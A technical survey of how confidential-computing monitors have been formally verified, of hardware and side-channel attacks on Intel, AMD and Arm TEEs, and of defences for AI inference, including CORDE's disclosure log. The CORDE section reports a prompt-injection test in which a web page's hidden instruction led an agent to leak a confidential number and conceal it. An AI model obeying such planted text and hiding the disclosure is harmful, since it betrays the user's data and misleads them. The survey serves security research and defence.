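There have been three efforts to verify Arm's Realm Management Monitor (RMM), the program that keeps confidential virtual machines (realms) apart under CCA. The first, by Columbia University and Arm in 2022, used Coq to prove that an early version of the monitor's C and assembly code was correct and kept realms' data secret and intact. The monitor runs on many cores at once, and two cores may work on the same page tables. Each core locks the next table before unlocking the current one, so no other core can change the path between them. The proof covers this kind of locking, and it holds even when the untrusted hypervisor decides which memory goes to which realm.

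Arm's own engineers took a different approach in 2023 because both the specification and the code were still changing. They used an interactive theorem prover on the specification and CBMC, a bounded model checker, on the code. They tested the behaviour of several cores running together instead of proving it.

The specification describes each command by conditions that hold before and after it. One command hands over a granule of memory from the hypervisor to the Realm world. Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying components of Arm Confidential Computing Architecture with ESBMC*, explain how Arm automatically turns such a description into a test program for the model checker:

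1. The program gives the registers and the monitor's internal state arbitrary values.
2. It records whether an error condition holds, for example that the address doesn't mark the start of a granule.
3. It runs the monitor's real C code.
4. It asserts that if the error condition held, the code returned the right error.

CBMC then looks for any starting values that break the assertion. Because the starting state is arbitrary, checking one call can cover calls made at any point in a long sequence. This shows only that the code follows the specification, so secrecy still depends on the separate work on the specification.

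Arm has been adding these checks to the automated system that tests its code after every change. Its engineers have confirmed and fixed several of the violations CBMC found. The 2023 work is weaker than the 2022 proof but more useful to a customer, because the checks can be rerun as Arm changes the code.

Wu and colleagues then ran a second model checker, ESBMC, on eight of the monitor's commands.

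| Command | Failed checks, CBMC | Failed checks, ESBMC |
|---|---|---|
| Activate a realm | 0 | 3 |
| Destroy a realm | 1 | 17 |
| Destroy a realm's data | 22 | At least 26 |
| Five other commands | 22 | 22 |

The two tools gave the same results on the last five commands, two of which had no failures. Their results differed on the other three commands, and the differences add up to the 23 violations that the paper reports as new. These are failed assertions, not 23 separate bugs, since one error can make many assertions fail. The researchers had confirmed only one, which came from converting a memory address to an integer, and Arm had already written a fix for it. CBMC had missed it because of a bug in its memory model, which one of its developers acknowledged. The proof's assumption that the checking tool is sound had failed in a small way, and running two tools on the same code exposed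 this. Neither tool's results covered data races between cores, which the researchers left for later.

### Monitors written in Rust

Newer projects often use Rust, a programming language whose compiler rules out many memory errors. Its rules about which part of a program owns a piece of data also make proofs easier.

VeriSMo (2024), from a team that included Microsoft Research, is a small module that protects a virtual machine from the inside. Under SEV-SNP, a virtual machine can have several privilege levels, and a module at the highest level can offer services that customers once got from the hypervisor, such as storing secrets and checking which code may run. The team used Verus, a verifier for Rust, to prove that VeriSMo works as specified and protects the virtual machine's confidentiality and integrity. The main difficulty was that a hostile hypervisor can interrupt the module and change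 the machine's state at any time. The proof handles this interference in one layer and the module's own parallel work in another. The team also found a confidentiality requirement that AMD's design for such modules had overlooked.

ACE, an IBM research project, is building a confidential-computing monitor for RISC-V. Its developers defined a general architecture that doesn't depend on one maker's processor, and then implemented a monitor for it in Rust. By 2023 they had a method for connecting the design, the code and the security guarantees, but only part of the formal model. ACE was at an earlier stage than VeriSMo, which had a finished proof.

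### Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

The Nitro Isolation Engine is the clearest case of a verified monitor that customers use. It is a small Rust program beneath AWS's hypervisor that controls the second translation table, which maps each virtual machine's addresses to real memory. The rest of the hypervisor has to call it to do anything with a customer's memory or registers. Saidi announced in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the engine runs on all rented machines that use AWS's Graviton5 processor.

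Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, names seL4, CertiKOS and SeKVM among the projects that inspired the work. AWS defined a restricted form of Rust, described its meaning in the proof assistant Isabelle, and proved the following about the program:

- **Correctness.** Each verified call does what the specification requires, always finishes, and never causes a memory error or crash.
- **Confidentiality.** The program satisfies a form of noninterference that lets a virtual machine release certain information.
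- **Integrity.** Operations on one virtual machine do not affect the private state of another.

Isabelle did not cover the locks that coordinate several cores, so AWS verified those with Verus and another tool, Iris.

The proof grew from around 260,000 lines in December 2025, according to Mulligan, to about 330,000 in a 2026 conference abstract by Chong, Dockins and colleagues. The 2025 announcement described the engine as verified for all operations, but the 2026 abstract gives a narrower list: the main calls for managing virtual machines, power management, various utility calls, and part of the code that handles faults. AWS had not yet verified the management of PCI devices or the virtual interrupt controller.

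AWS verified only one component of the hypervisor, though Saidi calls the result the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. AWS designed that component so that the rest of the hypervisor cannot reach customers' data. The proof assumes that the Rust compiler and the processor are correct.

AWS presents the engine as protection against AWS's own operators as well as other customers. But AWS designed the processor, wrote the engine, verified it and runs the servers, so the hospital in the earlier examples would have to trust one company for all of this. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs, which would at least let outsiders judge whether the specification is right.

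### Models of AMD's and Intel's designs

Research on AMD's and Intel's confidential virtual machines has focused on models of the design. This approach dates back to HyperWall, an academic forerunner of AMD's SEV. Szefer and colleagues modelled how a customer starts a virtual machine on HyperWall, treating the network and hypervisor as one attacker that can forge or replay messages. Using a model checker, they confirmed that the customer would detect any tampering if the processor is trustworthy and both sides hold valid certificates.

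Weerasena and colleagues used Rosette in June 2026 to model AMD's SEV, including the later SEV-ES and SEV-SNP, from public specifications and reference implementations. They checked 14 confidentiality properties and 7 integrity properties, all of which passed, in 33 seconds altogether. They also checked 2 availability properties. One of these required that a virtual machine that is ready to run eventually makes progress, and it failed, as it should have, because AMD doesn't promise this.

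The researchers' conclusion that they proved the guarantees of the SEV platform goes further than their evidence, because they did not examine AMD's firmware, microcode or circuits. The published check for page ownership, for example, assigns a page to virtual machine number 42 and tests whether the model lists any other number as its owner. This can reveal a mistake in the design, but the check would still pass if AMD implemented the rule wrongly. The model also assumes that the cloud company set up the server correctly, and it leaves out SEV-TIO, AMD's direct connection to devices such as GPUs.

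Some of the same researchers had checked models of Intel's TDX in 2024, covering the life cycle of a virtual machine and the protection of its memory. *Cerisier* (2026), which develops a way to prove properties of programs that rely on attestation, notes that this work also checked models.

Google's security reviewers examined the real TDX components rather than a model of them. In their first review, in 2023, they considered 81 possible ways to attack TDX and confirmed 10 flaws, according to Weerasena and colleagues. Reviewers can find errors in code that a model leaves out, but they can't establish that none remain. A full proof would also need to cover the two loaders that install the TDX module. As Swidowski and colleagues describe, the first loader checks and installs the second, which checks and installs the module, so a flaw in either could let in a module that nobody had verified.

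### Proofs written with AI

Researchers have settled for verifying models partly because proofs take so much work to write, and AI is reducing that work. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof that covers the actual compiled RISC-V bytes of xv6, a small operating system kernel used for teaching. AI agents running in Anthropic's Claude Code helped write the proofs and intermediate specifications. The researchers didn't need to read the proofs, because Rocq checks every step.

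The researchers still laid out the overall plan, helped design the intermediate specifications, and wrote prompts totaling about three times the paper's length. The project found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel. It also found a bug in the formal model of RISC-V that the proof relies on, the same kind of error that Serval's tests had found in 2019.

Hickey (2026) reports in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* that one researcher with consumer AI subscriptions directed agents that produced application code, a compiler, a small control program and a RISC-V processor design in five weeks. The processor design went to a shared chip-manufacturing run. No human wrote any of the circuit description or reviewed any of the proofs. The proof checker Lean checked the mathematics, and an automatic tool checked that the circuit matched its design at the last stage.

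Neither project verified a TEE. But a kernel does much the same work as a monitor, such as managing page tables and separating programs, so the methods should carry over. People would still have to decide what "secure" means for a particular monitor and write it down correctly, and Serval's comparison of noninterference definitions suggests that subtle mistakes are easy to make.

### Processor hardware

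The hardware unit that Tan and colleagues verified in 2023 belongs to a design called Sequestered Encryption, in which software only ever handles encrypted values. To add two secret numbers, the unit works as follows:

1. The processor sends the unit two ciphertexts and the instruction to add them.
2. The unit decrypts both with a key that never leaves it, and adds them.
3. It attaches 64 fresh random bits to the 64-bit result and encrypts the two together.
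4. It returns the 128-bit ciphertext.

The random bits make the same value encrypt differently each time, so an observer can't match repeated ciphertexts as they can on current AMD and Intel servers. The unit also has no instructions that use a secret to choose which code to run or which address to read. A program that must choose between two answers computes both, and a special instruction selects one without revealing which.

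The researchers claim that no program can leak secret data from this design, either directly or through digital side channels such as timing and memory access patterns. They proved by hand that if each secure instruction obeys certain rules, such as having timing that doesn't depend on the data, then no sequence of instructions, and therefore no program, can leak a secret. They then used JasperGold, a commercial tool, to check the rules on seven versions of the circuit, four of them deliberately flawed.

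The proof takes the random number generator, the ciphers and the key exchange with the user as given. It also covers only confidentiality. The attacker may run any program on the encrypted data, so the proof would show that the hospital's records stay secret, but not that the server ran the right model on them. Decrypting and encrypting around every operation would also add a lot of work for a language model, which needs billions of multiplications per token.

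In *Specification and Verification of Strong Timing Isolation of Hardware Enclaves*, Lau, Bourgeat and colleagues (2024) specify and verify hardware isolation against timing side channels between programs that share a chip, a problem closer to today's servers.

Hardware proofs can also contain mistakes. *Cerisier* cites VRASED, a TEE whose developers had verified both its hardware and its software. Other researchers later found various errors in that verification.

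### What has no proof

None of these projects verified GPU firmware. NVIDIA's code is closed-source, so outsiders cannot verify it. They could model the design, as Weerasena and colleagues did for SEV, but NVIDIA has published much less than AMD has.

The proofs about processors also tend to leave out the connection to the GPU, over which an AI service sends its prompts and weights. Weerasena and colleagues omit AMD's device connection, Serval's proofs exclude devices that access memory directly, and AWS hasn't yet verified its code for managing PCI devices.

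| System | What researchers checked | Tool | Outside the proof | Do customers use the verified version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo | Assembly code | Dafny | Bootloader; monitors on several cores | No |
| Komodo on RISC-V | Compiled binary | Serval | Devices with direct memory access | No |
| Keystone | Interface design, by hand; code, for some kinds of bug | Serval | Whether the code follows the specification | No verified version; developers fixed the bugs |
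| SeKVM | Code of the core | Coq | Correctness of the processor | No |
| Arm RMM, 2022 | Code of an early version | Coq | Later versions | No |
| Arm RMM, 2023 and 2024 | Specification and C code | Theorem prover, CBMC, ESBMC | Cores running in parallel, which Arm only tested | Arm runs the checks on its reference code |
| VeriSMo | Rust code | Verus | Correctness of the processor | No |
| ACE | Part of the design, by 2023 | Coq | Most of the monitor, by 2023 | No |
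| Nitro Isolation Engine | Most main functions of the Rust code | Isabelle, Iris, Verus | PCI devices, interrupt controller, compiler | Yes, on Graviton5 |
| AMD SEV | Model from public documents | Rosette | Firmware, microcode, circuits | Customers use the design, but nobody proved that the product matches the model |
| Intel TDX | Model | Model checker | The module's code and its loaders | As for AMD SEV |
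| Sequestered Encryption | Circuit design and instruction rules | JasperGold, proof by hand | Key exchange, random numbers, physical leaks | No |
| NVIDIA GPU firmware | Nothing, in any of these projects | None | All of it | Customers use it without a published proof from this list |

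## How have protected systems been broken, and would proofs have prevented it?

Between September 2025 and November 2026, researchers published more than ten attacks on the protections that Intel and AMD sell for cloud servers. None of the attacks broke code that had been proved correct, but this is weak evidence for proofs because researchers have mostly verified models of Intel's and AMD's designs, not the products. A more useful question is which assumption each attack broke and whether the proofs make the same assumption.

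### Attacks on the memory bus

Four of the attacks used an interposer. In each case the attacker also controlled the operating system or hypervisor.

WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observes the traffic. Because the encryption in Intel's server version of SGX is deterministic, the researchers could match recurring ciphertexts to their contents. The attack violates the assumption that ciphertext reveals nothing, and it exposes the keys that sign attestation reports. Keysight (2025), a test equipment maker, puts the cost of the setup at about $1,000.

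Battering RAM, by KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, interferes with memory traffic. Its board makes two addresses lead to the same memory cell while the server is running. Firmware checks for such pairs only at start-up, on the assumption that the memory layout stays fixed. The researchers could read and write SGX enclave memory and falsify attestation for AMD's virtual machines. KU Leuven puts the cost at under 50 euros. The same team had broken AMD's protection in 2024 with an attack called BadRAM, and software fixes followed. The university attributes the new attack to the hardware architecture, which software cannot easily fix.

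WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory, according to SecurityWeek. TEE.fail, published in October 2025, works on the DDR5 memory in current servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues built the equipment for it from second-hand parts for under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of around $170,000 for such a setup. They attacked an Intel machine whose attestation status was fully up to date and extracted the key used to authenticate its reports. Anyone who holds that key can sign a report for any computer, even one with no protection.

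This also defeats the check on the GPU, because the hospital relies on the processor's report to know that the software doing that check is running. The researchers forged that report and presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own. They then ran a chat service that passed NVIDIA's check while running without any TEE. On AMD's newest processors, they extracted signing keys from a standard cryptographic library inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD's Ciphertext Hiding did not prevent this, because it hides ciphertext from the hypervisor but not from someone reading the memory bus.

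*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a board with $159 worth of parts that makes chosen writes to memory disappear. Because server memory has no freshness protection, the processor accepts the old value. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the attack is the first interposer attack to alter DDR5 traffic instead of only observing it, and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

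The researchers demonstrated two attacks on TDX. In the default memory mode, they switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode and copied its memory in plaintext. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working. They then restored the original data, so the victim's attestation status did not change. Intel's optional mode with authentication codes prevents this attack. Neither mode prevents the second, in which the attacker starts a malicious virtual machine and replaces its measurement with that of a trusted program. The TDX module then signs a valid report containing the false measurement.

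A hospital that checked this report would send its records to the malicious machine. The stronger mode therefore protects the memory of a virtual machine the hospital already uses, but not the check the hospital uses to decide whether to trust one.

### Is physical access really out of scope?

Intel and AMD replied that their products do not promise protection against these attacks. Intel did not enter WireTap or Battering RAM in the public vulnerability catalogue, noting that its engineers had described the limits of the encryption in 2021. It recommended the mode with authentication codes against attacks like Battering RAM, and suggested that owners prove which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold for them. After TEE.fail, Intel said its position had not changed. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD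 likewise announced no mitigations for TEE.fail, a month after it had refused to provide any for physical attacks that make two addresses share a memory cell.

AMD has released fixes for at least one attack that it places outside its threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that needs physical access and could let someone run their own code on the security processor. AMD released the fixes in December 2025 as an extra layer of defence. It may have made this exception partly because firmware updates could help, whereas Intel told the TEE.fail team that no microcode update can change how its existing processors encrypt memory.

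The researchers answer that physical access is easier to get than it sounds. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that DDRop needs one brief visit to the server, after which the attacker works entirely through software. They say this access could come from technicians and contractors who can reach the racks, from tampering with parts during delivery, or from governments that compel a company to let them in. KU Leuven adds that such an attack leaves no trace.

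The chip makers can fairly say that they published the exclusion years before the attacks. Intel dropped its earlier replay protection because the counters did not scale to a cloud server's memory. The exclusion also matters little to a customer who fears an intruder in the hypervisor, because such an intruder normally cannot touch the machine. But customers also buy confidential computing for protection from the cloud company itself, whose technicians can touch the machine, and the exclusion removes much of that protection.

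The mismatch is worst where the machines have no physical security. Chuang and colleagues studied blockchain networks that let anyone join with a machine at home, provided it passes attestation. These networks used TEEs to avoid trusting the operators, but the chip makers rely on the operators to protect the machines from physical tampering. The researchers broke the secrecy of one such network by extracting a single machine's key.

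After their disclosure, several of these networks began checking that a machine is in a known data centre, or accepting only processors on an approved list. An AI developer could apply the same rule before releasing its weights to a machine. This would stop a forged report from a machine outside the approved sites, but not an attack by staff at one of them.

### Attacks by a malicious host

A second group of attacks needs no physical access. The attacker controls the hypervisor and sometimes the boot firmware. AMD says its SEV-SNP protection trusts neither, so the company can't call these attacks out of scope.

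StackWarp, which the CISPA research centre in Germany made public in January 2026, exploits an undocumented configuration bit. By changing it, a hypervisor can shift the stack pointer of a confidential virtual machine that shares a processor core with the attacker's program. A program uses the stack pointer to find its temporary data and the place to continue after a function finishes, so shifting it can make the program use the wrong data or run the wrong code. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) calls this an architectural attack, meaning that it changes what a program does and not only what an observer can infer. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that the attack can recover a private key from one faulty signature, bypass password prompts and run code with full privileges inside the virtual machine.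 AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates the flaw 4.6 out of 10, which seems low for an attack that gives the host control of the protected machine.

Most of the other attacks target the Infinity Fabric, the network inside an AMD processor that carries data between its cores, its security processor and memory. The security processor relies on the fabric to deliver its writes to memory when it sets up the reverse map table, but the untrusted boot firmware configures part of the fabric.

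In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) used altered boot firmware to divert those writes, so the table never received its protective entries. The hypervisor could then read and change a virtual machine's memory after the customer had checked the machine's report, or give a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one. The forgery worked every time. *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* (Tom's Hardware) dates the public disclosure to April 2026.

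Three related attacks followed the same idea by different routes:

- **BreakFAST** redirects the security processor's own requests into the network that configures the chip. AMD (2026) blamed registers without a lock and warned that an attacker might run code on the security processor.
- **Staleus** changes a caching setting, so that the security processor works with outdated memory contents. Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *Staleus*, report that it always succeeds. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* says instead that a practical attack depends on precise timing.
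- **Mior** sends the security processor's reads and writes to a device that the attacker controls. The initialisation checks pass, as *Mior* (2026) explains, while critical memory protections remain unset.

The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that Mior's method for reading and writing a protected machine's memory worked in all 1,000 attempts. The researchers used a graphics card because they believe the security processor checks the values it writes by reading them back, and the card could return them. They tested one Zen 5 processor and consider the previous two generations potentially affected.

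Skyfall, made public in the same week of November 2026, only reads data. The hypervisor makes a virtual machine fail to start, and some of the virtual machine's saved state stays in the processor's cache, where the hypervisor can recover it. *SKYFALL* traces this to gaps in AMD's defences against an earlier group of leaks. The team recovered register contents and a disk-encryption key, although it had modified the test machine to pause while the key was in the registers.

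| Attack | What the attacker controls | Consequence | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | Hypervisor, and a program on the same core | Runs code in the virtual machine | Microcode from July 2025 |
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and boot firmware | Reads and changes memory; forges reports | Server firmware in November and December 2025 |
| BreakFAST | Administrator rights on the host | Possible code execution on the security processor | Firmware updates, May 2026 bulletin |
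| Staleus | Hypervisor | Reads and changes memory | Security advisory |
| Mior | Hypervisor, boot firmware and a device | Reads and changes memory; forges reports | Firmware dated August 2026; full platform update planned for December |
| Skyfall | Hypervisor | Reads register contents and keys | Microcode dated August 2026; platform update planned for November |

These fixes reach the hospital only if the cloud company installs them, and the cloud company may be the attacker. Schlüter and colleagues point out that researchers have to warn cloud providers before customers, so possible attackers learn of a flaw before possible victims. The hospital can protect itself by checking the version number in the attestation report. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists the lowest version number that a customer should accept for each processor after the Fabricked fix. An attacker who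 can fake a measurement on an unpatched chip should still be unable to fake the version number, because AMD's chips derive their signing keys from the firmware version.

The long list of AMD attacks does not show that Intel's design is safer. Schlüter and colleagues chose AMD because it publishes documentation and some source code, whereas Intel's equivalent check is proprietary and they could not test it. They note that a Google review of TDX found no weakness to malicious boot firmware, but that the reviewers complained about missing specifications. Staleus does reflect a difference in design, because it depends on a separate security processor, which TDX and Arm CCA do not use.

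### Leaks from the model's own behaviour

AI software can leak information even when the TEE it runs in works as designed. In *HyperTheft*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024) recovered model weights from patterns in the ciphertext of a neural network running in AMD's SEV. The recovered weights produce a model that behaves like the original, but they are not an exact copy. Schlüter and colleagues cite a companion attack that recovers users' inputs in a similar way. On newer AMD processors with Ciphertext Hiding, and on TDX, the hypervisor can't see the ciphertext, so such attacks would need an interposer.

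Memory accesses can leak weights without any ciphertext. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes recovering them from SGX enclaves by watching which parts of memory the network's activation functions use. (An activation function is the simple non-linear step between two matrix multiplications.)

Prompts are now at greater risk than weights. Before a model processes a prompt, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens by looking up pieces of words in tables. The tokenizer usually runs on the CPU, even if the model runs on a GPU. The tables' addresses stay fixed while the service runs, so an observer who knows the layout and sees which entries the tokenizer looks up can work out the words. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OTRO*, describe an attack called TDXRay that did this on Intel TDX without physical access. It reconstructed prompts with over 90% similarity to the originals,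 even though all the virtual machine's memory stayed encrypted.

The standard defence, oblivious RAM, hides which entry a program reads by shuffling the data and adding decoy reads. A tuned version made the tokenizer about 19 times slower and the wait for the first token 3.1 times longer on average. Because the tables never change, OTRO can keep several shuffled copies and reshuffle one while the others answer lookups. On a TDX machine with an H100, it added almost no delay for long prompts, but it still leaks the prompt's length.

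Jo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SparSEEty*, found a leak deeper in the model. In some models, most neurons (the units within each layer) output zero for any given token, and fast serving software skips their weights, so which weights it reads depends on the text. Without physical access, the researchers watched which memory pages a TDX virtual machine used and learned which neurons were active. Monitoring only 100 neurons let them reconstruct prompts and answers with a score above 0.95 on BLEU, a measure of text similarity where 1 is a perfect match.

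A rough calculation shows why so few neurons are enough. Telling 100,000 possible tokens apart takes at least 17 yes-or-no answers, since 2<sup>17</sup> is about 131,000, and 100 neurons give 100 answers per token. Many of these answers carry little information because the neurons are rarely active, but the attacker can also use the language model to guess the likely next words.

The attack slowed the model by only 3.7–7.2%, which a customer might not notice. However, the attacker needs a copy of the underlying model, and the attack applies to software that skips inactive neurons on the processor. A hospital could avoid it by turning that optimisation off. Forough and colleagues found no systematic study of whether the attention step or the stored working state leaks similarly.

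Some leaks require no access to the server. Chat services usually send their answers in small pieces as the model writes them, and encryption hides the text but not the size and timing of the pieces. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes classifiers that use these sizes and timings to recognise whether a conversation is about a chosen topic. Someone on the hospital's network might therefore learn that a patient is asking about a particular illness. *NetEcho* (2025) aims to recover whole conversations. It estimates the length of each token from packet sizes, which is easiest when each packet carries one token.

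*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) found that different models produce distinguishable traffic, and that the type of prompt affects the timing even for the same model. A TEE does not prevent this, because the observer is outside the machine.

### The attacks against the proofs

The table lists each attack and the assumption it broke. The last column is a judgement about what kind of proof would have exposed the problem.

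| Assumption | Attacks that broke it | What would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| The trusted firmware makes every necessary check | Fabricked, in part | A proof of the firmware code, if its specification required the check |
| The security processor's writes reach memory | Fabricked, BreakFAST, Mior | A model that includes boot configuration |
| All parts of the chip see the same memory contents | Staleus | A model that includes the caching settings |
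| Each address leads to its own memory cell | Battering RAM | A model of the memory bus |
| Memory returns the last value written | DDRop | A model of the memory bus |
| Ciphertext reveals nothing | WireTap, TEE.fail, HyperTheft | A model in which equal values give equal ciphertexts |
| The processor core behaves as documented | StackWarp | No existing proof |
| Nothing leaks through the processor's caches | Skyfall | No existing proof of a commercial processor |
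| The program's memory accesses do not depend on secrets | TDXRay, SparSEEty | A proof about the AI software, which nobody has published for these systems |
| The attacker sees only the server | Whisper Leak, NetEcho | No existing proof of a TEE |

A proof of the firmware code alone would have caught very little. AMD attributes Fabricked to a missing check that the fabric's settings were locked, but a proof finds a missing check only if the specification calls for it. Suppose the specification said that after setup, the table must contain an entry barring the hypervisor. The firmware writes that entry, and in a simple model every write changes memory, so the proof succeeds. On the real server the write went elsewhere, so the table never contained the entry. Requiring the firmware to read the entry back would not have been enough either, if the Mior team is right that it already does.

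Proofs of the code find errors in a program's own logic. Google's reviewers reported a flaw in TDX that let a hypervisor take over a protected virtual machine, and proofs are better suited to catching that flaw than to catching any attack in the table.

To expose Fabricked, a researcher would have to give the modeled attacker one more operation, the ability to change where an address leads. A model checker could then find the failure in a few steps. The published models of SEV-SNP leave this operation out. Paradžik and colleagues did not model the reverse map table. Weerasena and colleagues assumed that the cloud company had set up the server correctly, although Fabricked had publicly broken that assumption two months earlier.

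A full model of the fabric may not be feasible. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, by the group behind these attacks, argues that the fabric's settings span dozens of components and that nobody can test them exhaustively or verify them formally at scale. A smaller proof might be enough if it showed that the table's addresses lead to memory when the settings are locked and that nothing can change them afterwards. But it would have to cover every setting that affects routing, and only AMD has the complete list. Mior, a separate flaw from the one AMD fixed after Fabricked, shows how easily a setting gets missed.

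For the attacks on the memory bus, proofs would mostly have confirmed the lack of replay protection that Intel had already acknowledged. But a model could also have shown, before anyone built a circuit board to attack the bus, that without this protection a lost write allows a forged measurement even with authentication codes turned on.

Outsiders cannot currently prove that a processor is free of flaws like StackWarp and Skyfall. Nobody outside AMD could have modelled a configuration bit that AMD had not documented, and the SEV model that researchers checked was based on public documents. Researchers have verified that some hardware prevents certain leaks between programs, but only for designs whose circuits they could inspect.

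The memory-access attacks on prompts were more predictable. In 2017, Subramanyan and colleagues showed that SGX does not keep an enclave's data confidential from an attacker who can inspect its memory tables, and SparSEEty exploits a similar view of a TDX virtual machine. Chip makers leave software developers to deal with this exposure, so the missing proof concerns the tokenizer and the serving software. It would have to show that any two prompts of the same length produce the same memory accesses. OTRO aims for this property, but its developers support it with a design argument and measurements, not a machine-checked proof.

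## How can one check what the AI software inside does with the data?

Even on uncompromised hardware, an attestation report identifies a program only by its hash, and a program with a known hash can still log every prompt. Reproducible builds and transparency logs connect the hash to source code, but somebody still has to read that code to find out what it does. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* that a confidential virtual machine doesn't by itself restrict what its software sends over the network or writes to disk. Researchers have tried to solve this problem by restricting the code, by having the hardware sign the result of a test, and by replacing trust in the hardware with a mathematical proof.

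### Checking GPU programs before they run

Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built *Honeycomb*, which inspects the machine code of each GPU kernel before launch and rejects it unless it provably stays inside its own memory. One of their examples is a kernel that fills a stretch of memory with a single value. It runs as 128 blocks of 256 threads, and each thread writes one 4-byte number to the address

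base + 4 × (256 × block + thread)

The block number is at most 127 and the thread number at most 255, so the last write starts 131,068 bytes after base. Honeycomb's validator calculates this without running the kernel. The application supplies base only at launch, so the developer states a precondition that base must lie at least 131,076 bytes below the top of the application's private region. A monitor checks the actual value before every launch. Together, the calculation and the check cover every possible run of the kernel.

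This fails for an access such as a[b[i]], where the address depends on a number stored in memory. The developer then has to add a check that runs every time. Neural networks rarely need such checks, because matrix multiplication accesses memory in a regular pattern. An image network and the language model BERT needed none, and language-model workloads ran about 2% slower. A more powerful validator could accept more kernels, but the solver Z3 alone would add about 525,000 lines to the TCB.

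Honeycomb also removes the compiler and the GPU driver from the TCB, making it 18 times smaller than that of a Linux-based system. It does this with two monitors. One runs in the application's virtual machine and launches only kernels that have passed the check, and the other sits beneath the GPU driver. While specifying how the driver should behave, the team found five bugs in AMD's Linux driver, which its developers have fixed.

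Honeycomb would stop another customer's GPU program from reaching the hospital's patient records. A tampered kernel in the developer's own libraries could still read them, because it runs inside the same application, but it could not copy them out of that application's GPU memory. The developer's software on the processor receives the finished summary in plaintext, and Honeycomb would not stop it from sending a copy anywhere. The prototype ran on only one model of AMD gaming card, and Mai and colleagues leave out side channels.

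### Letting data out only on the record

An AI agent has to send some data out, since even a web search reveals part of what the user asked. Shiina and colleagues at the company Acompany therefore propose a rule they call "confine or declare". User data stays inside by default and may leave only after the system records its exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log that the user can read. Their system, CORDE, appeared in November 2026.

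A test of CORDE used a prompt injection. A user gave an agent a confidential reference number, told it not to share the number, and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to open another web address with the reference number in it and not to mention this. The agent obeyed, and its reply gave only the opening hours. CORDE did not prevent the leak, but the log contained the outgoing address, including the number.

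The user then sent the provider a description with the number blanked out. A second agent, running inside the protected area, read the saved conversation and traced the leak to the web page. CORDE logged that agent's report before the provider could see it. The model left the reference number out of the report, but nothing in CORDE enforced this.

The threat model assumes that the provider will look at private data if it can do so without a trace but, to protect its reputation, will avoid anything that leaves a record or causes an error that users can see. Whoever runs the machines may control the operating system and hypervisor. Users trust the TEE hardware, the login system, and whoever reviewed the code. Side channels and what recipients do with the data afterwards are out of scope.

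CORDE runs two services in separate TEEs. The inference service runs the agent and the model, and the ledger service keeps the log. The design depends on seven properties.

| Service | Required property | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Data leaves only after the ledger confirms an entry with the same user, contents and recipient | Data leaves unrecorded |
| Inference | Each instance uses one fixed ledger and tells users truthfully which one | The provider records entries in one log and shows users another |
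| Inference | The key to saved conversations never leaves the service and has no other use | The provider decrypts old conversations from disk |
| Ledger | It confirms an entry only once the entry is permanent | An entry disappears after the data has gone out |
| Ledger | A user who reads the log gets every earlier entry, unaltered | The provider deletes entries or restores an old log |
| Ledger | It creates its own identity key, keeps it inside and signs its answers with it | A substitute ledger answers the user |
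| Ledger | It releases the conversation key only to a verified inference service tied to the same ledger | Unverified software opens old conversations |

For the first property, CORDE relies on the type system of the programming language Rust. A prompt arrives wrapped in a type called UserValue, which ordinary code can't open. Functions that send data out accept only another type, DeclaredValue. The program can get a DeclaredValue only by submitting an entry to the ledger and waiting for confirmation. The compiler rejects a program that tries to send the wrong type. Sending a DeclaredValue also uses it up, so one entry can't cover two disclosures.

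Inside specially marked blocks, the program can unwrap one user's data and compute with it normally, and CORDE wraps the results again. CORDE also protects data that reveals something indirectly. For example, if a program sets a variable to "cardiology" whenever a prompt mentions chest pain, CORDE treats the variable as user data, even though it contains none of the patient's words. A separate checker follows every function called from these blocks and rejects unauthorised writes to anything outside them. The prototype's six blocks total 184 lines, but the checker had to inspect 41,622 low-level statements, mostly in libraries. This took under eight minutes.

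The ledger numbers each user's entries consecutively. To read the log, the user sends a fresh random number, and the ledger signs it together with the latest entry number, n. A user who then receives signed entries 1 to n knows that none is missing.

The team measured how much time CORDE's logging added on 723 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. The average task took 153.66 seconds without CORDE and 154.34 with it, an increase of 0.44%. Each task made an average of 18.5 outside calls, and logging took 43 milliseconds per call, or 0.8 seconds per task. The percentage is low partly because the model was slow; an agent that made the same calls in 15 seconds would take about 5% longer with logging. The agent also solved only 13% of the tasks, with or without CORDE, so the benchmark provides little evidence of how a capable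 agent would behave. All 13,402 requests that reached the simulated services matched an entry in the log.

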